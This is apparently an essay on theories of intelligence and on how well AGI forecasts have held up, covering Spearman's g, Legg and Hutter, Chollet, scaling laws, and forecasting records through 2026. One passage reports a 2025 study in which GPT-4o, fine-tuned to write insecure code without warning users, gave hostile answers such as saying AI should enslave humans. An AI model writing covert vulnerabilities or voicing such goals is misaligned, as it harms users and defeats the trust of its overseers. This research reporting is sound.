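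The three physicists compared how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gain is faster than the loss. Where they did not know a number, they assumed the most dangerous value. For example, they assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough. They then divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain to get what they called the safety factor, and the reaction dies out if this is above 1.

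The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, but only to about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees. Real bombs heat the air to a few million degrees. Heating a large enough ball of air to the dangerous temperature would require fissioning about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

The report still called for more work, because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it even less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979, two other physicists calculated that a catastrophe would require oceans with 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

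Good theorists can also leave something out. In 1954, American designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about six megatons. It released 15, because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would hardly react, added to the explosion.

Nobody can do a similar calculation for AGI. The physicists knew that energy is conserved, could list the possible reactions, and could put a worst-case value on each unknown. AI researchers have no comparable conserved quantity or list of possibilities. Their nearest equivalent to the safety factor is r, the returns to research, which they estimate from past trends and cannot derive from any law. The safety factor stayed above 1 even on the worst assumptions, but plausible values of r range from below 1 to above it.

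The lack of a theory of intelligence does not show that AGI is impossible. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or even whether one is possible. But Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines. Without that theory, engineers could build engines but not reliably tell what was safe. In 1803 one of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four people.

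### Five questions

A theory that settled the arguments about AGI would have to answer these questions:

1. How far can ability rise above the human level?
2. What does each further gain in ability buy?
3. Is intelligence one ability or many?
4. Can any goal go with any level of ability?
5. How much human power comes from shared culture and tools, as opposed to individual brains?

Physics partly answers how intelligent a machine could become. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second, so nothing in physics stops a machine from thinking much faster than a person. But a dog that thought a million times faster would still not learn algebra, because speed is only one kind of ability.

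### The general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a single general factor, g, contributes to every kind of mental test. In his model, a person's score on test i is

score = λ_i × g + s_i

where λ_i, the test's loading, measures how strongly it depends on g, and s_i covers everything specific to that test. If all the quantities are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56.

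Most psychologists now put g at the top of a hierarchy, so intelligence is both one ability and many, depending on the level. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory as having 16 broad abilities below g, such as reasoning about new problems and long-term memory, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those.

The correlations do not prove that g is a single thing in the brain. Another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that they would also appear if the mind had many small, independent parts and each test used a lot of them. Suppose there are 100 equally important parts and each test uses a random 50. Two tests will share about 25 parts, so their correlation will be about 25/50, or 0.5, even though there is no general factor.

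The main weakness of g for predictions about AGI is that it describes differences between people. Someone with an IQ of 160 scores higher than all but about one person in 30,000. The scale has no zero, so this does not make them 60% more intelligent than average, and nobody can work out what an IQ of 1,000 would be like or whether it could exist. The theory also does not predict what goals an intelligent system would have. Its one clue about culture is that average scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the 20th century. Genes do not change that fast, so schooling and other changes in people's surroundings must account for most of the rise.

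AI models show a pattern similar to g, in that those that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI can therefore place them on a single scale, where GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. The models might have a general ability, or companies with more computing power and data might simply improve all of a model's abilities at once, much as Thomson's independent parts could produce correlations in people.

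### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to define intelligence for any possible agent. They described it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simpler environments get more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth.

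Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits. The weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that gets the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.5. A generalist that gets 70% of the reward in each environment scores 0.7 × 7/8, or about 0.61, and so counts as more intelligent.

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives more weight to shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would need to know which programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever. Tivy replies that a machine does not have to be perfect to surpass people, and can use approximations. He is right, but this does not establish how far a machine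 that people could build would surpass them.

Legg and Hutter's theory guarantees that intelligence has an upper limit but does not show how far below it people are. It measures intelligence as a single number but does not specify what resources it would take to increase that number. The theory is clearer about goals, because rewards come from the environment and the same agent would pursue whatever they favoured. It does not treat culture separately. A library is part of the environment, and whatever an agent achieves by reading the books counts fully towards its measured intelligence.

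The formula also depends on the programming language used to measure a program's length, and Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that an unusual choice of language can make a foolish agent look highly intelligent. Another problem is that AIXI treats itself as separate from the world, so it cannot represent the possibility that someone could destroy the computer it runs on. A real machine would need to represent this possibility to decide whether to protect itself.

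### Efficiency at acquiring skills

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, objected in 2019 that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough data. A program that plays chess well after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays decently after 50. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

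intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how much the task differs from anything in the system's prior knowledge. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10,000. If neither had any useful knowledge at the start, the first is 100 times as efficient. If both started with knowledge worth 100 rounds, the totals are 200 and 10,100, and the first is only about 50 times as efficient. The result depends heavily on how one counts prior knowledge, and the prior knowledge of a model trained on much of the internet is very hard to count.

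This problem affects the results from 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the test that uses unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to AGI Society. One of Newport's readers pointed out that the best models had scored no more than 2% on the test early in the year. But the action count excludes Astra's training. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the near-perfect result to OpenAI's own harness, the software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly, so the harness may have made the test fairer, but the intelligence then belongs to the model and its harness together.

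Chollet's measure gives the best account so far of what a gain in intelligence would achieve. A learner that is twice as efficient needs half as many examples, which helps a lot when examples are scarce, as with a rare disease, and little when they are plentiful. The measure also implies a limit, because no learner can get more from its experience than the experience contains, though nobody knows how close people are to that limit. Chollet considers intelligence general only relative to some range of tasks. Each task supplies its own goal, so the measure works with any goal. What a person has learned from their culture counts as prior knowledge or experience, so it lowers their score for a given level of skill.

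### Culture and the collective brain

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people dominate the Earth more because they learn from one another than because of individual brainpower. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived well. Like the Yandruwandha, they ate flour from nardoo, a local fern, but they did not know all the steps needed to keep it from destroying vitamin B1 in the body.

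Experiments support part of this view. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space and quantity, but were much better at learning from others.

Henrich uses a simple model to show why contact matters. Geniuses have a 10% chance of inventing a tool by themselves, but only one friend each. Sociable people have a 0.1% chance and ten friends each. Anyone whose friend has the tool has a 50% chance of learning it from them. If a is the chance of inventing the tool alone, n is the number of friends and p is the share of people who end up with it, then

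p = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − p/2)^n

For the geniuses p is 18%, and for the sociable people it is 99.9%, although each of them is a hundred times less inventive.

According to Henrich's theory, a group's power rises with its size and the connections between its members, so improving one brain adds little unless others can copy what it discovers. In this view, intelligence is mostly a collection of learned skills, and people also learn many of their goals from their culture. The ceiling on ability depends on the group, and the theory does not establish where it is.

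The theory gives much less reason to worry about a single brilliant machine, which might be as helpless as a lost explorer, than about millions of connected ones. AI models learn from the written part of human culture, and developers can copy what one system learns to others. In Henrich's model, if the chance of learning from a friend were 100%, everyone would end up with the tool even with one friend each. But much of what people know, such as how a particular factory works in practice, isn't written down, and machines would have to learn it by other means.

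### Whether general intelligence exists

Some critics think the idea of general intelligence is a mistake, and they often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. The theorems show that all methods of learning or searching perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose someone has to guess the last digit of a three-digit sequence of ones and zeros, and all eight sequences are equally likely. If the first two digits are both 1, the third is as likely to be 0 as 1, so guessing that the pattern will continue is right half the time, and so is guessing that it will break.

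The no-free-lunch theorems show only that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world, not that AGI is impossible. If they ruled out general intelligence, they would also rule out people being more generally intelligent than mice. The real world is not a random choice from all possible worlds, and patterns in it often continue. Legg and Hutter avoid the theorems by giving more weight to simple environments.

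Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly in December 2025 about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said it does not, and that people only seem general because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to solve. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but said the brain is extremely general and could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

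LeCun supported his view with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting them into two groups. A description of every connection in the brain would take roughly 3 × 10^15 bits, so brains can represent at most 2^(3 × 10^15) of these ways, which is a tiny fraction of the total.

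The arithmetic is sound, but nearly all of the ways of sorting that brains can't do are random lists that no one would ever need. The same limit applies to any machine that fits in the universe. LeCun himself said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. The arguments about AGI require only that machines can do what people do, so it doesn't matter whether human abilities are "general" or a large bundle of special ones.

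### Testing machines like people

*A Definition of AGI* is the most detailed attempt to apply a theory of human intelligence to machines. Hendrycks and his colleagues based their measurement on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, choosing ten broad abilities and scoring each out of 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
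| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Weighting the scores equally and adding them up are both choices. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding lets strengths make up for severe gaps. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which gives GPT-5 zero because it scored zero for storing memories. Averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result gives 49%. The paper averages over a range of such methods, from lenient to strict, and gets about 24%. An employer might prefer a strict method, since being good at mathematics doesn't make up for an assistant forgetting everything overnight.

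Some of the gaps have since narrowed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested models' working memory by having them search boxes for hidden tokens.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 out of 1 on a harder version of the test, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.48.

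It is less clear that such tests measure the same thing in machines as in people. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards is also likely to reason well, so the test is a useful clue to their reasoning, but a memory chip can store billions of digits and cannot reason at all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from the decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results, which are recent and open to dispute. Hendrycks and his colleagues also say that their score does not directly predict automation.

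### Scaling laws

The best quantitative predictions about AI come from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as developers make it larger and train it on more data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 language models:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of pieces of text it learns from. With 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the loss is about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

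Researchers have suggested reasons why the scaling laws hold, but none is generally accepted, and nobody can yet say when the laws will fail. Johannes Kepler was in a similar position in the early 17th century, when he described the orbits of the planets accurately without knowing why they had that shape. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity later explained the orbits and showed when Kepler's rules would fail, for instance when two planets pull on each other.

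The formula also does not show what a model with a lower loss can do better. A fall of 0.13 might mean slightly better grammar or a new ability to find errors in proofs. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because people do not write predictably. It is not a limit on intelligence. A model that came close to it might have to be extremely capable, since predicting the last chapter of a detective novel can require working out who did it.

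### Goals and ability

Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A chess program, for example, searches for the moves that lead to the highest score, and a programmer who changed one plus sign to a minus could make it search just as skilfully for ways to lose.

A few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. A thermostat cannot aim to end poverty, because it has no way to represent poverty, and a machine that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood what is right would want to do it, in which case a sufficiently intelligent machine might become good without anyone's help. It would be unwise to depend on this, because plenty of intelligent people knowingly do wrong.

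Bostrom's claim is about what is possible, so it doesn't help much to predict which goals developers are likely to produce. In real models, training can change skills and goals together. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that when they trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user, it also gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This supports Bostrom, because a little extra training gave a capable model very different apparent values. It also shows that developers cannot assume a model's goals will stay the same while they teach it a new skill.

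### Intelligence and power

Even a complete theory of intelligence might not show who would end up in control. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that debates about AGI should be about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because of better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people who use it.

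They make an exception for games such as chess, in which a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They expect few important tasks to be like this, partly because chance limits what anyone can achieve. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best possible forecaster will be right 60% of the time, so an AI could beat a person who is right 58% of the time by only two percentage points. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

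These predictions are useful because evidence could prove them wrong. But if many more tasks became like chess, the person in the partnership would only approve the AI's decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that someone who must approve every decision often stops checking them carefully, or loses business to a less careful competitor. They would rather have people control AI through audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns.

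The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, physicists should be running the world, and they are not. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. The steam engineer Richard Trevithick died poor, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, and does not expect one AI to outwit humanity.

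Legg and Hutter have an answer to the example of Stalin. Their formula averages performance over a huge range of environments, so it would count how well he would have done as a beggar or a shipwrecked sailor, not only as head of the Soviet state. Because his power depended heavily on one environment, it is weak evidence of his intelligence in their sense.

Comparisons between people also cover only a narrow range of intelligence. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who is best, yet very few short people play professionally. Similarly, intelligence may explain little about which people have power but still explain why humans have more power than chimpanzees.

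One reader of Patel's essay replied that AI could combine talents usually found in different people. Thousands of copies might share one goal and have both a physicist's understanding of nature and a politician's understanding of people. Patel's point about inventors supports this reply, because groups, rather than individuals, turn intelligence into power, and AI systems could form very large groups. But the copies would still need people to give them authority, or machines that let them manage without it. Distinguishing intelligence from power therefore weakens Tivy's argument, which concerns "organized general intelligence" and a whole industry of machines, less than it weakens the fear that a single machine could gain control just by thinking.

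### What no intelligence could know

Chaos limits prediction however intelligent the predictor is. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is wrong by e, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, the forecast lasts for

T = d × log₂(E/e)

where d is the time the error takes to double. Suppose the error doubles every two days and starts at 1/32 of the useless level. It doubles five times before the forecast becomes useless, so the forecast lasts ten days. Halving the first error adds only two days, and making the measurements a thousand times more accurate adds about 20. Quantum physics prevents anyone from measuring everything exactly, so no machine could extend such forecasts forever.

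But people handle chaos without predicting it. They carry umbrellas and build flood defences, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. A very capable AI could do the same on a larger scale, as long as it could keep observing the system and correcting its own actions. If it lost contact with the system, the effects of its actions would soon become unpredictable. Chaotic variations may also average out, which is why people can predict that July will be warmer than January.

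Missing data sets a different limit. Suppose 1,000 explanations of a disease are equally likely, and each experiment has only two possible results. Ten experiments can distinguish up to 1,024 explanations, but nine can distinguish only 512, so even a perfect scientist would need ten to be sure of finding the right one. A less capable scientist might need hundreds. Intelligence can therefore save a great deal of work, but it cannot reduce the number of experiments below ten or make a patient's body respond to a drug any faster. It also cannot recover information that no longer exists, such as what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, if nobody recorded it.

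Mathematical logic also limits what a machine can prove, but this does not show that superintelligence is impossible. One of Newport's readers argued that it does, because any fixed set of rules for proving theorems leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine would need human help with them. But nobody has shown that people escape the same limit. The argument also assumes that a superintelligence must make no mistakes and need no help, which is not part of the usual definition.

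### What each answer would change

As far as anyone knows, none of these limits lies at the human level, and none of the theories shows how far above it a machine could get. The answers would matter more to some arguments than to others. An intelligence explosion needs a high ceiling and gains that do not become too hard to achieve, while the argument about work needs neither. Permanent institutions depend more on whether an AI's goals stay the same as it learns. Gradual disempowerment depends on how well machines can take over the culture and organisations that give people their power.

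| Argument | Answers that would strengthen it | Answers that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | The ceiling is high, and each gain in ability helps to produce the next | The ceiling is just above the best researchers, or progress mostly waits for data |
| AI makes institutions permanent | A system can keep any goal while it learns | Learning changes a system's goals, or leads all intelligent systems to the same values |
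| Machines replace workers | One general ability to learn covers new jobs as well as old ones | Work needs many separate abilities, some of which machines find hard to acquire |
| Machines take control by force or cunning | Greater intelligence brings power by itself, and can go with hostile goals | Power depends on authority and tools that people can keep, or intelligence brings concern for people |
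| People lose influence gradually | Human power comes from shared culture and organisations, which machines can learn to run | Culture and organisations depend on trust and unwritten knowledge that machines cannot acquire |

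## How far the outcome can be predicted

No theory of intelligence lets people calculate what AGI would do, so they make predictions by extending trends, surveying experts and comparing the present with the past. Fisher and Severini argued in January 2025 that all these methods depend on beliefs about history that technical knowledge cannot confirm or refute. There is now nearly two years of evidence relevant to that claim.

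### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini call people "transformationalists" if they believe that AGI could arrive soon and would profoundly change society, and "skeptics" if they doubt that AI can or will do this. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

| Position | View of the future | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | The transformation is inevitable | Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil |
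| Weak transformationalist | It is likely, if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible | Nick Bostrom |
| Weak sceptic | People can forecast technology over the long run, but transformationalists use the wrong model | Theodore Modis |
| Strong sceptic | Nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead | The philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu |

The two strong positions are not mirror images. A strong transformationalist claims to know the outcome, and a strong sceptic claims that nobody does.

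According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide the camps:

1. Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
2. How far ahead is it reasonable to forecast technology?
3. Will innovation speed up, continue at a steady pace or stall?

They treat the last question as a matter of whether new ideas or bottlenecks multiply faster. Progress accelerates towards a singularity in the first case and stagnates in the second.

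Expertise in AI helps less with these questions than one might expect. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has attributed his fears partly to being "mildly depressed". Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead, but only 31% of those invited to the more recent ones replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. The respondents may therefore have been mainly people who already took the singularity seriously.

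### How the choice of curve decides the forecast

In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase began around 1600. If it ended in 1900, after 300 years, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, and human thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the limit would come in about 2025. Adams expected that by then progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

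His result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60. If he had counted in months, the electrical phase would have lasted only 60 months, or five years, and thought would have reached its limit before 1906.

Adams also had some real data. He had noticed that world coal output doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. If it had kept doing so, output in 2025 would have been about 5,800 times that of 1900, but it was roughly 12 times as large.

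Kurzweil accepts that any single technology levels off in an S-curve, but he thinks a new technology then takes over with a steeper curve, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, answers that all growth under competition has a limit, and that what looks like exponential progress is the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

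This disagreement is larger than it sounds. The table compares growth without a ceiling with two logistic curves. All three start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 91,294 | 999 |

With imperfect data, nobody could tell the three apart after five years. After 20, the largest is about a thousand times the smallest.

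Modis ran into this problem with the internet. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), he put use at 68% of the population in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% elsewhere, and concluded that the boom was over and that significant growth elsewhere would have to wait a couple of decades. His S-curve levelled off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini point out that about 92% of Americans now use the internet, and the share is still rising. Growth in the rest of the world also came sooner than he predicted. More than half of humanity was online by the end of 2018, and APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) puts the total at about 6 billion out of 8.3 billion people, or 72%.

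Modis chose a suitable kind of curve, since a percentage cannot exceed 100, and he called his figure notional. But he got the ceiling wrong, which is the hardest part to estimate from early data. Technology as a whole has no obvious maximum, so Fisher and Severini object that fitting an S-curve to all of history assumes a limit rather than discovering one. Fitting an exponential curve likewise assumes that there is no limit.

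Today's forecasters similarly disagree about whether METR's "time horizon" grows faster than exponentially. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions".

Small changes in the assumed pace of AI progress can move a forecast by years. In May 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was about three hours. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon doubled every four months. He also guessed that once it reached a year, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Growing from three hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 9.4 doublings,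 or just over three years at a constant four months each. It would take about two years if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and nearly five if each took 10% more.

### The record of recent forecasts

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, about technological progress and threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts in the field had given it 24.6%.

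Forecasts made much closer to the event also fell short. The table draws on that tournament, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a spring 2026 survey.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% likely (superforecasters, 2022), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 |
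| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

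The largest errors were in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven with a million-dollar prize for each. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 and only 10% by 2027. As late as April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* could fairly say that no single new result was "a world-beating breakthrough".

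In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%, with each problem taking an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. One result was a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens admitted to having thought that result "complete science fiction". Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal models.

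djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Nor was AI merely good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

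A few forecasters, by contrast, expected AI to progress faster than it did. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to 75% in July. The heads of AI companies were also somewhat too optimistic. Todd found that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

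Todd attributes his errors partly to his choice of trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters did no better overall than a rule that extended the current trend, or one that assumed nothing would change.

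AI may soon help with the forecasting. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by about 20 points per question in spring 2025. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that by summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This is still consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, but it would not take much more improvement in AI to test that prediction.

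### Abilities and social effects

Forecasts about society have been wrong less often, at least among careful forecasters. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. They expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, a much smaller error than predicting a mathematical breakthrough 28 years later than it happened.

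Bold public predictions about society have done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, and only one, about an olympiad medal, had come true. Three of the four failed predictions were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The collection favours bold predictions, so it does not represent forecasters in general.

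The 2022 tournament suggests why such predictions fail. Its participants underestimated AI's performance on tests but overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median expert had expected 0.6 million. Somebody has to pay for such machines, build them and find customers, and much the same is true of using AI in a hospital. The mathematical results clearly show the gap between what AI can do and its practical effect. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of them so far, though he has no doubt that some of the ideas will eventually have practical value.

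Forecasts of AI's abilities have so far been less accurate than forecasts of its effects on society. But the better record on society is weak evidence of skill, because little has changed. Someone who predicts an ordinary economy every year will be right until the year when an accurate forecast matters most, and Jones and Tonetti's simulations show that growth figures might give no warning.

Experts now expect AI to have larger social effects than they did before. In spring 2026, 53% of them thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, as electricity was, up from 38% the previous summer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On average, they gave a 24% chance that it would be as important as agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be as important as the rise of humans.

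### When forecasters expect AGI

The same survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Combined with the 80% estimate, this gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters put the median year at 2047.

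The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In response to METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down, at which point a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than do without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists others who have revised their views, including Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

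Differences in definition cannot explain the gap between these forecasts. Matching the top experts is harder than outperforming 90% of professionals, yet Lifland and his colleagues see at least a 35% chance of it by the end of 2027, while the panel gave the easier goal about a 20% chance by 2039.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress usually think AI will lack data from other fields, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds.

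A single year also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range. In its survey, AI researchers gave a 20% chance that automating all jobs would be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance that it would be by 2103.

### The three questions in late 2026

One half of Fisher and Severini's question about machine intelligence has become easier to answer. Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI that learned from humans would not outperform them. AI has since outperformed humans in mathematics, whether or not it understands its proofs. The dispute about GPT-6 Astra showed that the other half, whether people could recognise AGI, is as open as before.

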